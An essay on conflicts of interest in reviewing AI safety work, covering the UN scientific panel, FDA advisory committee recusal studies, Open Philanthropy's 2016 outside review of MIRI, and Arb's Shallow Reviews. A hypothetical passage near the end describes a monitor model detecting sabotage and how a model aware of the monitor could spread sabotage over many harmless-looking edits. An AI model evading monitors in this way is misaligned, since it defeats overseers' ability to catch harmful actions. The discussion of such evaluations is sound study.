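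The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a written rule requiring disclosure. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), the resolution that created the panel, provides for 40 members, who serve for three years and produce an annual summary of research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. Candidates must disclose all conflicts of interest, which "could include financial, professional and personal interests", and keep doing so if appointed. An early draft from the United Nations (2025) only encouraged disclosure, though it explicitly covered "actual, potential and perceived" conflicts. The next draft made disclosure compulsory and dropped those words, an omission that matters little under the National Academies' definition of a conflict.

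The resolution does not require anyone to publish the declarations, name who should assess them, or provide for recusal. It is stricter about money given to the panel itself, and calls for donors' voluntary contributions to be made public. It allows no more than two members with the same nationality or affiliation, which stops one employer from dominating. A shared funder could still dominate, since forty people at forty institutions might all depend on one foundation, and the resolution doesn't mention this. A candidate might reasonably count such a grant as a financial interest, or might not think of it at all.

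In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (July 2026), Tucker, Dignum and colleagues pointed out that the panel's first report included no declarations of members' interests. The report named its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) without giving amounts or conditions. The critics stressed that these omissions were not evidence of capture. They asked for published declarations and a standing committee with recusal rules. Their article ended with an editor's note disclosing, in one sentence, that its publisher, Tech Policy Press, had also received a grant from the Omidyar Network.

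A committee would have had real cases to settle. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists co-chair Yoshua Bengio as co-president of LawZero, a non-profit that does AI safety research, and as chair of the International AI Safety Report. These roles are public, but the resolution doesn't specify whether he should stay out of passages on the kind of work LawZero does. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that Ukraine raised a possible conflict involving an expert nominated by Russia when the General Assembly appointed the panel, but a diplomatic debate is a poor place to decide whether one scientist is fit to judge another's work.

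Recusal would not address all of the critics' complaints. Tucker and colleagues also observed that the report's emphasis on the most advanced AI and on catastrophic risk resembled the research agendas of some of the panel's best-known members. They did not doubt those members' integrity. But a panel chooses its emphasis collectively and early, before members face any particular judgement they could recuse themselves from.

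### What exclusion achieves at the FDA

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is one of the few review bodies whose records can show whether excluding people with financial ties makes a difference. Its advisory committees of outside experts discuss in public whether a drug is safe and effective, and often vote, though the agency makes the final decision. Transcripts record how each member voted and which members declared financial ties, so researchers can recount the votes without those members.

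*FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, describes how the FDA screens committee members for conflicts of interest. Before a meeting, members fill in a form about investments, contracts, grants and other interests, including those of spouses and dependent children. If staff find a financial conflict, the member cannot take part unless the agency grants a waiver. It may do so if its need for the member's expertise outweighs the risk from the conflict, or if the interest is so small that it is unlikely to matter. It can separately authorise members to take part when their relationships only make them look partial.

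The FDA issued 496 invitations for 17 meetings of the committees that review opioids, held between June 2018 and May 2025. Fifteen invitations ended in recusal, some of them voluntary, and the agency granted one waiver and seven authorisations. The waiver went to someone who held $25,000 to $50,000 of stock in two competing firms, less than 5 percent of that person's investments outside property. GAO found these results comparable to those of other FDA committees. Nine of the other drug committees received no waivers between June 2018 and September 2024, while the cancer drug committee received 24, the most of any.

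These rules have changed over time. Congress capped the number of waivers in 2007 and removed the cap in 2012. In 2019 the FDA withdrew its ten-step guidance for judging financial conflicts, and it had not published a replacement by March 2026. GAO objected that the public could not tell whether the agency was deciding consistently. Unpublished rules may still guide officials, but they give the public little reason to trust the resulting decisions.

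Lurie and colleagues (2006), in *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, studied all 221 meetings of the FDA's drug committees from 2001 to 2004. At 73 percent of the meetings, at least one member or voting consultant declared a conflict, yet members were recused from only 1 percent of their appearances. To test whether conflicts affected votes, the researchers chose one yes-or-no question about a specific product from each of the 76 meetings that had one.

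They then removed the votes of everyone with a tie to the drug's maker or a competitor. The margin became less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings, more favourable at 8, and stayed the same at 4. The majority did not change sides at any meeting. Some of the shift at the 31 meetings is arithmetic rather than evidence of bias. If a committee votes 12 to 0 for a drug and three members have ties, removing them shrinks the margin by three, even though they voted like everyone else.

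A better test compares members with and without financial ties at the same meeting. Lurie and colleagues did this for meetings with divided votes. Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees*, later examined a much larger sample of 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. She separated members whose only ties were to the sponsor (the company seeking approval) from those who also had ties to its competitors.

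| Member's tie | Study | Likelihood of voting for the drug, compared with untied members |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor or competitor | Lurie and colleagues | 1.10 times as likely |
| Competitor | Lurie and colleagues | 1.20 times as likely |
| Sponsor | Lurie and colleagues | 0.74 times as likely, but from only 11 meetings and compatible with no effect |
| Sponsor only | Pham-Kanter | Odds 1.49 times as high |
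| Both sponsor and competitors | Pham-Kanter | Odds 1.16 times as high, compatible with no effect |
| Seat on an advisory board for the sponsor only | Pham-Kanter | Odds 4.97 times as high |

If a member without ties has a 60 percent chance of voting for a drug, odds 1.49 times as high correspond to a chance of about 69 percent, and odds 4.97 times as high correspond to about 88 percent. Advising a company is therefore a much stronger warning sign than an unspecified tie to it. Neither study assigned ties at random, though, and companies may choose advisers who already like their drugs.

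Even a real bias in individual votes will rarely change a large panel's decision. Suppose two of twelve members have ties only to the sponsor, and those ties make each nine percentage points more likely to vote yes. Together they add about a fifth of a vote on average, which matters only when the panel is almost evenly split. This fits the findings of Lurie and colleagues. The Los Angeles Times' *Conflicts on FDA Panels Detailed* reported that no result in the 221 meetings would have changed, but the recount could test only the 43 meetings that had both a usable vote and a voter with ties.

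Excluding members with conflicts would have changed the outcome in some prominent cases. At a 2005 meeting on three painkillers, committee members who had taken consulting fees from the manufacturers cast 93 percent of their votes in favour of the drugs, compared with 56 percent for members without conflicts. Without the conflicted members, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market. Lurie and colleagues describe this case, but it fell outside the period they studied. In a later review of cancer drugs, one of six outcomes would have been different without the members who held waivers, according to the Pink Sheet's *Cancer Accelerated Approval On Trial*. Both cases attracted attention partly because the ties made a difference, so they are a poor guide to how often ties change outcomes.

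The 2006 study can't show how much good the FDA did by excluding some members over conflicts of interest, because it doesn't measure how they would have voted. The agency's supporters read the study as proof that the conflict policy worked. They may be right, since the exclusions might have left only members with milder conflicts.

For AI safety, the size of the panel matters most. The typical FDA committee in the 2006 study had nine members and four voting consultants, who could outvote a biased colleague. In a state-of-the-field review, one author often writes an entire entry, and nobody votes on it. Recusing that author means someone else makes the whole judgement, so the rarity of changed outcomes at the FDA is weak evidence against recusal here. Pham-Kanter's results also suggest that the rules for shared funders should depend on whom else they pay. A funder that supports every organisation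 in a ranking gives the reviewer little reason to favour one of them, although it may make the reviewer too kind to all. A funder that supports only two of the five is closer to an exclusive tie.

### Objections to exclusion

Excluding experts with conflicts can deprive a panel of the expertise it most needs. When an FDA committee met to consider whether the diabetes drug muraglitazar harmed the heart, no cardiologist was present, partly because the committee's only one had a conflict. HBW Insight's *Current, Former US FDA Advisory Committee Members' Reform Idea* describes a survey in which current and former advisers overwhelmingly wanted experts with conflicts to take part without voting. That is close to IARC's arrangement, and it would have let the cardiologist attend. It works best when the experts with conflicts mainly supply facts. If only they can judge whether an experiment was any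 good, an author without a conflict will end up copying their opinion.

Cooper and Golec make a stronger claim, that members with industry ties improve a committee's decisions. Policy & Medicine reports that their study for George Mason University's Law & Economics Center found that committees with such members agreed more often with the FDA's final ruling and with the outcome implied by stock prices. But the FDA hears a committee's advice before ruling, and investors try to predict the ruling, so agreement with either doesn't show that the committee was right. The Center's report also names the general counsel of the drug company GlaxoSmithKline in its opening pages.

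The number of available experts without conflicts depends partly on how hard institutions look for them. Lurie and colleagues found that on 7 of the 16 FDA committees, members declared conflicts in 20 percent of appearances or fewer. AI safety has far fewer experts to choose from, and how many would remain after recusal depends heavily on which ties count as conflicts.

A second complaint is that conflict rules catch financial interests but miss other conflicts. Xu, Emenanjo and colleagues explain that the FDA checks for personal and business relationships and past financial interests, as well as current holdings. In practice it looks at the relationships and past interests less closely. Most drug committees include a patient representative and a consumer representative. These representatives rarely receive money from drug companies directly, but many help to run advocacy groups that do.

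Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, searched meeting records, websites and annual reports for 234 meetings between 2013 and 2022. At 38 percent of the meetings, at least one representative was active in a group funded by drug companies, and at 11 percent, the company seeking approval was among the donors. Such ties belong in the "Other Involvements" section of the disclosure form, which takes up about 2 percent of the form. The FDA posts its financial waivers but has never posted its authorisations for members who merely appear partial.

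In AI safety, a reviewer and an author can share a funder without the reviewer disclosing it, because the money reaches the reviewer through a non-profit and the reviewer may honestly report no personal financial interest. A form that asked reviewers to name their employer's largest donors would fix much of this problem. Friendships are harder to identify, but a rule can ask about facts that suggest them, such as a shared address, a joint paper or a mentor in common. Open Philanthropy already asked its grant investigators about close friends and mentors. Some reviewers would lie or forget, but the form would still catch ties that nobody would have thought to mention unprompted.

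Recused people can also still influence the result. One FDA adviser was recused because he had invented a competing product, but he spoke in the public session of the same meeting. Lurie and colleagues also counted 47 occasions when a drug's sponsor had flown in a public speaker. In AI safety the influence would usually be harder to see. A reviewer who steps aside from a friend's entry can still talk to the colleague who writes it, and the two reviewers may share an office.

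Rules can't prevent such conversations, but they can require people with conflicts of interest to put their comments in writing. The inventor at least disclosed his conflict before he spoke, and the transcript recorded it. A state-of-the-field review could similarly publish recused colleagues' signed comments next to the entry. The author without a conflict would then have to defend the entry using evidence that readers can see, including anything a colleague first mentioned in conversation.

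## The case for reviewers from outside the field

Recusal works only if someone else can review the paper instead, and in a small field that person may have to come from outside. A logician or statistician who has never sought money from AI safety funders can call a paper weak without risking a grant or a friendship. Outsiders also haven't adopted the field's beliefs, so they may notice an error that all the insiders make.

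A more ambitious argument for outside reviewers is that researchers learn something about their work when they fail to persuade competent people outside their field. If a professor from another field reads a paper carefully and sees no point in it, the result is either unimportant or badly explained. Bad explanation is the lesser fault, but it still matters when researchers need other people to use their ideas.

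### Open Philanthropy's 2016 assessment of MIRI

Open Philanthropy tried outside review in 2016, when it was considering a grant to MIRI. It found MIRI hard to assess because much of MIRI's research fitted no established academic subject, so it commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and one graduate student, whose names it withheld. It also consulted four of its own technical advisers, all of whom had worked on AI safety: Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei.

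MIRI submitted five recent results. Four were about assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to prove. One outside reviewer gave the example of the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of pi. Nobody knows what it is, but a sensible reasoner would give it about a one in ten chance of being 7. The fifth was about software that can reason about proofs concerning software much like itself, as a program might need to do before installing its own upgrade.

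At Open Philanthropy's request, the selection favoured work by newer staff, partly to see what an extra employee might achieve and partly because Christiano might have collaborated on older papers. Avoiding those papers was a sensible precaution, and a smaller loss than doing without Christiano as a reviewer.

The outsiders and the advisers answered different questions. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, reprinted the email in which Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation, explained the plan to MIRI (*Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, 2016). The outsiders would judge whether the arguments were reasonable, how new and difficult the results were, and what they added to the understanding of reasoning. Beckstead specifically excluded AI risk from their task. The advisers would judge how far the results advanced MIRI's agenda and whether more such results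 would reduce the risk from AI.

Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains the reviews of the three finished papers, except those by one adviser who did not give permission.

| Subject of the paper | Outside reviewers | Technical advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Software that reasons about its own proofs | An important milestone, very well written; about 20 people in the world could start such a project at once | One found it about as promising as other safety research, the other less promising than usual |
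| Probabilities that respect logical relationships | Neither was impressed; one thought the theorems seemed correct but the problem uninteresting | Well written, but at best no special claim to relevance |
| Predicting answers that arrive after long delays | Both thought it added little and doubted parts of the argument | Reasonable technical quality, but at best no special claim to relevance |

The outside reviewers and the advisers agreed that the two probability papers were unimpressive, but they disagreed about the first paper. Its outside reviewer admired its rare combination of mathematics and programming. The advisers doubted that the paper would make advanced AI safer, because they doubted that such AI would reason by proving theorems. Both views could be right, because a paper can be good logic and still do little for safety.

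The outsiders' most useful contribution was on the third paper, which claimed that a program could eventually match the best available predictor, even if answers arrived after longer and longer delays. The proof used an inequality that limits the chance of a running total reaching some number *M*. One outsider noticed that *M* depended on the data, although the inequality holds only if *M* is fixed in advance. If *M* were the running total itself, for example, the total would be certain to reach *M*, but the inequality would put the chance below one.

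Two advisers also reviewed this paper, and the one whose review Open Philanthropy published didn't raise the problem. Both advisers wrote that they were not well qualified to judge the technical side of the first paper. Without the outside reviewers, Open Philanthropy would have had much less reason to trust its view of the mathematics.

The outsiders weren't always reliable within their own speciality, though. The first knew of no other paper on unlimited delays and thought a competent graduate student could derive the results in a day or two. The second cited a 2013 paper whose main theorem covered unlimited delays, and thought an expert would need a couple of weeks to derive the results and a month or two to write a correct proof. An editor who had hired only the first would have thought the work more original and easier than the second did.

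Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and that its agenda had little potential to reduce risk compared with other research Open Philanthropy might fund. It compared the reviewed output to one to three years of work by an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student. That comparison came out of a discussion with the technical advisers, so it isn't the verdict of eight independent academics.

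Open Philanthropy then gave MIRI $500,000 for one year. It had considered $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. It gave some money despite the reviews because it was unsure of its assessment, wanted more people and more varied approaches in the field, and credited MIRI with drawing early attention to the problem of giving AI the right values. It also thought MIRI's staff deserved something for the time they had spent on the review. The reviews therefore affected the size of the grant more than the decision to make one.

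### What MIRI said the outsiders had missed

MIRI (2016) called the reviews "generally negative" and described the criticisms as reasonable in general. But it was more confident than the reviewers in the two probability papers, because they had led directly to logical induction, a better method for assigning probabilities to unproved statements. Logical induction was the fifth result MIRI had submitted. It was still unwritten and confidential, so only Christiano and one of Open Philanthropy's programme officers reviewed it. The outside reviewers judged the two preliminary papers without seeing the result they had led to.

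Some of the objections also depended on what the work was for. An outsider complained that one algorithm's running time grew double-exponentially, which makes it useless in practice. Soares replied that MIRI wasn't looking for practical algorithms, and that even an impractically slow method was progress because existing ideal methods of reasoning cannot be computed at all. Another outsider found it almost self-defeating to ignore computing limits when the original question was how to reason with limited computing. That is a fair criticism of MIRI's whole approach, but it doesn't show that the algorithm fails to work as claimed.

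In other cases one side was right. The outsider who found the faulty step also asked why the paper had not used a standard forecasting method. Soares answered that the paper already contained an example designed to make that method fail. He conceded that the proof was "a bit lax", and MIRI published clarifications on two of the reviewer's other points. His reply did not specifically address the misuse of the inequality, for which the reviewer had suggested a fix. Readers with the right training can check both exchanges without having an opinion about AI risk.

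Outsiders may also favor the qualities valued in their own discipline. Open Philanthropy's review form included a question about how hard it would be for someone else to derive similar results, which is a natural question about a mathematics paper. Before the reviews, Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued that techniques useful for safe AI would probably have very simple cores, and that reviewers who had not struggled with the problem would think they could have invented them. If he was right, reviewers would give low marks for difficulty to the ideas MIRI most wanted to find. But weak ideas are often simple too, so a low mark for difficulty is little evidence for or against an idea's usefulness.

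Soares had predicted the results paper by paper. For the one on delayed answers, he gave an 8 percent chance that outsiders would call it good, 57 percent that they would be indifferent and 35 percent that they would call it bad. Suppose someone who thinks the paper worthless would have given a 2 percent chance of "good". The chance of a review short of "good" is then 92 percent if Soares is right about the paper and 98 percent if the sceptic is. A reader who starts at even odds should lower their confidence in the paper only from 50 to 48 percent:

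0.92 / (0.92 + 0.98) ≈ 0.48

A good review would instead raise it to 80 percent, since 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.02) = 0.8. If insiders can explain in advance why outsiders will dislike a paper, the outsiders' dislike is weak evidence but their praise is strong. The explanation has to come before the review, as it did here, because anyone can invent one after a bad review.

This defence doesn't cover everything the outsiders found. Soares had written that he would be quite surprised if anyone called the result on delayed answers incorrect, apart from typos, but one outsider wrote that its validity could not be established. He also gave the paper on self-checking proofs only a 10 percent chance of a good outside review, and it received one. Soares said that a goal of that research was to nudge specialists in program verification towards tools suited to safety-critical AI. An outside specialist's praise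 was direct evidence of success at that goal, and arguably better evidence than the advisers' doubts about theorem-proving AI.

### The later grants

A year later, Open Philanthropy increased its support for MIRI with a grant of $3.75 million over three years. Open Philanthropy (2017) attributed the grant largely to a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher. At least one of its close advisers considered this researcher outstanding, as did the machine learning community generally. Open Philanthropy also listed the reviewer's interest in AI safety among their qualifications. It added that because it had made more grants in the field, it worried less that a large grant would look like an endorsement of MIRI's approach.

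Before it received the favourable review of MIRI's work on logical induction, Open Philanthropy had been unable to find anyone with comparable qualifications who was as excited by MIRI's technical research. How much weight one enthusiastic review deserves depends on how many people the funder asked. If each of twelve reviewers independently has an 8 percent chance of being enthusiastic, the chance that at least one will be is 1 − 0.92¹², or about 63 percent. Open Philanthropy did not say how many people it had asked about logical induction. It did say that its advisers' views, on balance, still left it sceptical of MIRI's research, which helps readers judge how much weight to give the favourable review.

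Open Philanthropy changed how it set the amounts for its next two grants. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) records $2,652,500 over two years, including money added that November. In 2020 Open Philanthropy recommended a further $7,703,750. Both times, it said that its view of the basic pros and cons was largely unchanged and that the amount came from a committee's combined judgements. MIRI (2020) calculated that the new grant and the remaining 2019 money came to $4.38 million a year, roughly 60 percent of its predicted budgets for 2020 and 2021.

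Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* describes the committee's members as staff and "trusted outside advisors" who knew the relevant organisations. The members read material from the applicants, discussed it, and voted on how to divide a budget, and Open Philanthropy averaged their votes. The outside advisors were not necessarily from outside the field, so they may have shared errors that averaging would not have removed.

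Neither of the last two write-ups mentions new reviews by academics. By then MIRI was keeping most of its results private by default, so outside reviewers could not have repeated the 2016 exercise without its permission. Annual support had grown almost ninefold since 2016, and Open Philanthropy cited only one favourable technical review, from 2017, for any of the increases. There may have been good reasons to trust MIRI, but donors who wanted an outside opinion of its newer work could find very little.

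### Rejecting the premise and finding a flaw

Some outsiders think that advanced AI isn't dangerous, or that the money should go to work on present harms. They may then give a low grade to any paper about catastrophic risk, however good it is. Such a grade reflects the reviewer's opinion of the field and doesn't help readers judge the paper.

A simple way to separate the two judgements is to write the value of a paper as

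*V* = *p* × *r*

where *p* is the probability that the danger it addresses is real and *r* is how much the paper would help if so. Suppose an outsider puts *p* at 1 percent and *r* at 80 out of 100, while an insider puts them at 50 percent and 20. The outsider's overall score is 0.8 and the insider's is 10. A reader who saw only the totals would conclude that the outsider disliked the paper, when in fact the outsider thought it four times as good an answer to the problem. If both reviewers report *p* and *r* separately, readers can use their own estimate of the danger.

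Disagreement about premises can also divide insiders. In 2016 one adviser rated the paper on self-checking proofs as less promising partly because "I don't think we live in a world where this is an issue." The other adviser found its assumptions somewhat less plausible than those behind some other safety work, but thought it would be significantly more relevant if they held. One of the professors who disliked a probability paper was quite enthusiastic about its general area. Open Philanthropy made it easier to judge the work separately from its premises by not asking outsiders about AI risk at all.

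Tucker, Dignum and colleagues raised both kinds of objection to the UN panel's first report. They criticized the lack of declarations of interest, which the panel could fix whatever its members believe about AI. They also objected to the panel's emphasis on catastrophic risk. This second objection is mostly about priorities, and would stand even if every study the panel cited were sound. Someone who thinks catastrophe is likely could accept the first objection but reject the second.

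### Outsiders' own interests

Outside reviewers have no ties to AI safety, but they may still have something to gain or lose. One of the professors who reviewed MIRI disclosed that they were working on a neighbouring topic, how to make good decisions with limited computing, and found MIRI's version of the problem less interesting. The disclosure helps readers because most researchers think their own version of a problem is the interesting one. It is the only such statement in the published outside reviews, and readers can't look up the other reviewers' interests because the reviewers are anonymous.

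Reviewers from outside the field can have financial interests too. Open Philanthropy chose to give MIRI $500,000 partly because it expected to offer similar amounts to stronger academic researchers in the area. A computer science professor reviewing MIRI could reasonably have hoped for one of those grants, which would have been a possible reason to please the funder or belittle a competitor. There is no evidence that any of the reviewers did so. An academic who has never taken AI safety money may still want some, so a disclosure form should ask about planned applications as well as past grants.

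Reviewers also have an interest in defending their public positions. A professor who has told newspapers that fears about AI are nonsense would be embarrassed to praise a paper that takes them seriously, and a researcher who has spent ten years warning of catastrophe would be embarrassed to dismiss one. The reputation at stake might be a conflict of interest, though the belief itself isn't. An editor can easily check for this by reading what the reviewer has published.

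The technical advisers worked in the field, though not at MIRI, and their conflicts of interest were more complicated. MIRI noted that all four had co-written "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a recent paper setting out a different research agenda, and that Open Philanthropy had said it wanted to fund work on that agenda. In the published reviews, one adviser listed approaches to computationally limited learning that they considered better, including papers by Christiano and Steinhardt. Whichever adviser wrote this was recommending their own work or a colleague's, though they did warn that the list was very biased.

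Christiano had ties in both directions, having co-written "Concrete Problems" and, with two MIRI researchers, a 2015 paper. Of the advisers, he tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work. Open Philanthropy thought this might reflect his deeper understanding, since he had been thinking about the relevant topics the longest. It might also reflect the collaboration. The published record isn't enough to separate these explanations, because the same years of work gave him both his knowledge and his tie to MIRI.

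### Dividing the work

The 2016 assessment suggests a sensible division of labour, in which outsiders check whether the work is sound, including its proofs, statistics and code, and insiders judge whether it matters for the risk. Outsiders' training is most useful for checking soundness, and their opinion of AI safety matters least there. Others can also easily check their findings, such as a faulty step in a proof, regardless of who reported them.

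Outsiders need to know the aim before they can check the work, because the aim determines which simplifications are harmless. The authors could write one page explaining what the result is for and which features of the set-up they can't change, and the reviewers could send questions before grading the work. MIRI had warned that reviewers would need more discussion than they had time for, and Open Philanthropy saw no good way around this. One written exchange would be a start that takes little effort, and it would probably have dealt with the suggestion to use the standard forecasting method.

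In a hypothetical experiment, researchers at the fictional Pell Institute test a monitor, an AI model that watches another model write software and raises an alarm if it sees sabotage. They report that the monitor caught 48 of 50 attempts (96 percent) and flagged only 1 percent of harmless actions.

An outside statistician would first work out how precise the 96 percent is. If the 50 attempts are independent, a standard 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 87 to 99 percent. But the statistician reads the code and finds only ten different tasks, each run five times, with both misses on the same task. Runs of the same task resemble each other, so counting tasks is safer than counting attempts. The monitor caught every attempt on nine of the ten tasks, and the interval for that proportion runs from about 60 to 98 percent. The statistician would also ask whether the researchers had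 set the alarm's sensitivity using the same 50 attempts. If so, the statistician would rerun the test on new attempts.

None of this requires a view on whether AI will ever sabotage anything. An insider would ask whether the test resembles the danger. Pell's researchers had told a model to sabotage the software, and it did so crudely, in a single step. A more capable model that knew about the monitor might spread the damage over dozens of edits that each look harmless. If the model takes 10,000 harmless actions a day, the monitor will also raise about 100 false alarms. Someone who knows how companies use these systems could say whether staff would keep checking the alarms.

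The outsider could then test part of the insider's judgement. The insider would describe the slower kind of sabotage, and the outsider would run it and measure the catch rate. If the rate fell from 96 to 50 percent, nobody would have to take the insider's word that the first test was too easy. Where such tests are possible, they reduce how much an insider's ties can affect the verdict.

Outside reviewers can't settle whether future models will try to sabotage their users, or whether monitoring deserves more money than other research. Those judgements leave the most room for discretion, and under this division of work they are left to the people with the most ties. Ines Calder, who has written about monitoring with a colleague at Pell, would be an obvious person to ask, but she would be judging work that part of her own reputation depends on.

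## The case for using interested reviewers but changing the review

Ines Calder's position is common in AI safety, where most people who can judge a piece of research have some tie to it. An editor can accept these ties and design the review so that one person's interest can't do much damage. Courts work roughly this way. Nobody expects a lawyer to be neutral about a paying client, because an opponent answers the lawyer's arguments and a judge or jury decides the case.

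Changing the review can work even when nobody knows what ties the reviewers have. Disclosure and recusal both fail if a reviewer hides a friendship or forgets a grant. But a rule that reviewers may report only what a paper claims, or that a rival must also read every entry, restrains a reviewer with a secret tie as much as one with a declared tie. Nobody has to decide how biased a particular person is, and the field can still use its experts.

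An editor can ask reviewers to describe research without grading it, let critics publish anonymously, or pair reviewers who would like opposite verdicts.

### Describing without grading

The *Shallow Reviews* have mostly kept to description since the first edition in 2023. Under almost every entry, that edition listed criteria for judging an organisation, such as its operational security and its commitment to the common good, and put a question mark in place of a verdict. This was meant to remind readers how little people in the field know about each other. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* dropped the criteria as clutter, since the point had been made.

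| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links | About 200 | About 300 | About 800 |
| Who paid for the review | Nobody, but a grant application was pending | Donors on the funding platform Manifund, with a top-up from Open Philanthropy | Coefficient Giving |
| Where readers learn this | Near the end | In the acknowledgements at the end | Near the top |
| Funding of the research covered | Funders and rough amounts, where known | Funders and announced amounts, where known | Funders, mostly without amounts |
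| Compilers' opinions of the field | Editorial in the review | Editorial in the review | Separate essay |

The 2023 edition gave the frankest account of personal ties. Its author declared one conflict "in expectation", because he had applied to the Long-Term Future Fund for a grant to cover the review. He also named two research groups he often worked with and a third he had worked with before, and added that a research centre had once bought him a burrito. Just above this statement, he suggested that readers who had enjoyed the review donate to one of four organisations, including the Long-Term Future Fund. So even a review that gave no grades included a suggestion to fund a body from which its author hoped to receive money, though readers could at least see both facts together.

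Arb Research put its funder's name near the top of the 2025 edition, where more people will notice it, but didn't include a similar list of the compilers' working relationships. That funder, Coefficient Giving, is also listed under its old or new name as a funder in at least 26 of the roughly 70 entries, by a hand count, and some entries name no funder. The 2024 edition often gave amounts, such as $74,000 for Simplex, a small interpretability group, and about $2.6 million for EleutherAI's interpretability work. Without such figures, readers of the 2025 edition can see that the review and a research programme share a funder, but usually not how much the programme depends on that funder.

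Many of the people who checked the 2025 draft had a more direct interest in it. Arb Research asked ten friends in AI safety to review the roughly 80-page draft, then asked 50 technical researchers to look quickly at the parts they knew best. Of the 34 people it thanks by name, 18 are also among the main people in at least one entry, though one of them appears only under Google DeepMind. A nineteenth wrote papers that the review lists, and "et al." may cover others. These counts come from comparing the names with the entries by hand, and are not Arb's own.

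This overlap is mostly a strength when the review is a list of facts. The review thanks Vanessa Kosoy, one of three people it names under the learning-theoretic agenda, a mathematical research programme. Few people could be better at spotting a missing paper on it. But her involvement would have been a serious problem if the compilers had asked her how promising the programme was.

### Where judgement survives

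Reviewers who don't grade papers can still express opinions about them. Emergent misalignment is the finding that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it misbehave much more widely. Arb Research calls this a new agenda that "quickly led to a stream of exciting work". Coefficient Giving funds that work, and Owain Evans, who is named in the entry, helped with the review. The praise may well be fair, but readers who think the list is neutral have no reason to discount it. The 2024 edition states that it doesn't comment on quality, then immediately links to one researcher's choice of the year's best work.

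Choosing what to include also takes judgement. In 2024 the compilers described their criterion as "vibes", meaning whether a piece of work seemed relevant to them. They collected every post on the Alignment Forum and reviewed the top 100 by novelty and karma, the score a post gets from forum members' votes. Insiders' votes therefore helped determine which posts the compilers read closely.

Arb Research used a more systematic method in 2025. It searched for papers with certain terms in the title or abstract, and separately gathered all the papers of about 120 AI safety researchers. A language model filtered the results, and people then reviewed them by hand. Arb considered every paper by the 120 researchers, but other researchers' papers usually had to contain the search terms or catch someone's attention. Arb warns that leaving out a paper or researcher is not strong evidence against their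 relevance.

Outsiders can check Arb Research's review for favouritism because Arb published its code and 3,300 candidate links, whereas most reviewers leave no record of what they rejected. Someone could compare how often the review included papers by the 34 named helpers with how often it included other papers on the same topics. If, for example, it included 40 percent of the helpers' papers and only 20 percent of the others, the gap wouldn't prove favouritism, since Arb may have asked those people for help because their work was central, but it would show an auditor where to look.

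Researchers can also ask for their work to be included. After the 2024 edition came out, a researcher whose work had been in the 2023 edition commented that it was missing, and the compilers added a section for it. Anyone could have done the same, though it helps to read the forum and be comfortable asking.

The choice of critiques matters more, because a new researcher may read them as the standard case against a topic. Arb Research looked for them through citations, links between forum posts and manual searches. It found technical critiques somewhat rare and thought its coverage was probably poor. It also generally left out "social network critiques", mostly because of the review's scope. The phrase could mean criticism of the field's social ties, which would include complaints about conflicts of interest, or criticism posted on social media, where such complaints often appear in informal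 remarks. The 2024 editorial had at least referred readers to two writers who alleged "community failures".

A dispute in 2024 shows how much discretion this leaves. The list included the researcher Adam Gleave's critique of guaranteed safe AI, an approach in which AI systems produce outputs that demonstrably meet a formal safety specification. A reader asked the compilers to remove it because it gave no reasons and was "mostly just vibes". A compiler kept it, since it came "from someone contributing to the project", and put the reader's objection in a footnote. The reply could mean either Gleave or the reader, so the compiler treated a tie to the project as a reason either to take Gleave's criticism seriously or to resist the reader's request to delete it. Both would be sensible, but a different compiler could easily have removed the critique without readers of the finished list knowing.

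Another comment on the 2024 edition pointed out that the Nate Soares piece listed as a critique of the same approach was actually his attempt to summarise the plan. The commenter had already made this point about the 2023 edition. By 2025 the entry no longer listed the Soares link among its critiques, but it still listed Gleave's.

The 2025 edition also includes a table grading five large AI companies. Arb Research gives each company an average safety score, from 17 to 51 percent, based on three other raters: Zach Stein-Perlman, the organisation SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute. Using outside grades keeps Arb's own opinion out of the scores, but readers then need to know about the raters' interests. Stein-Perlman is also a listed critic of all five companies, so his views count in both the scores and the criticism. The review also lists the Future of Life Institute as a funder of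 four research programmes. These facts don't make the scores wrong, but they should appear next to the table.

The average also hides disagreement. A company with an average of 33 percent might have received 33 from every rater, or 10, 20 and 69. In the second case, a reader would want to know which rater gave the 69 and why. Printing the three scores separately would take two more numbers per company.

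### Errors that interested readers catch

The best example of an interested reader improving the 2025 review concerns AE Studio, a for-profit company that does some alignment research. A commenter supplied "our actual outputs" and reported that all three titles in the company's entry were invented. The links led to real work with different titles. The entry also listed a critique called "The 'Alignment Bonus' is a Dangerous Mirage", which didn't seem to exist. Its web address contained placeholder text, and the commenter concluded that a language model had generated it.

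Arb Research had used language models for narrow tasks, including some of the formatting, and said it was watching the results closely. The compilers and their draft readers still missed the inventions. Most readers skimming such a long list would not compare a paper's title with the page behind the link, but someone who had worked on the papers would recognise the mistake at once. The commenter wondered how many other sections had the same problem.

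The entry now has the correct titles, but its line for critiques is empty. The company had much more reason to report a false criticism than to look for a real one. Asking people to check their own entries generally has this weakness. Suppose an entry contains 20 errors, half of them flattering to the researchers and half unflattering. If the researchers report eight of the ten unflattering errors but only two of the ten flattering ones, ten errors remain, eight of them flattering. The entry is more accurate than before, but it now misleads readers in the researchers' favour, which it didn't previously do.

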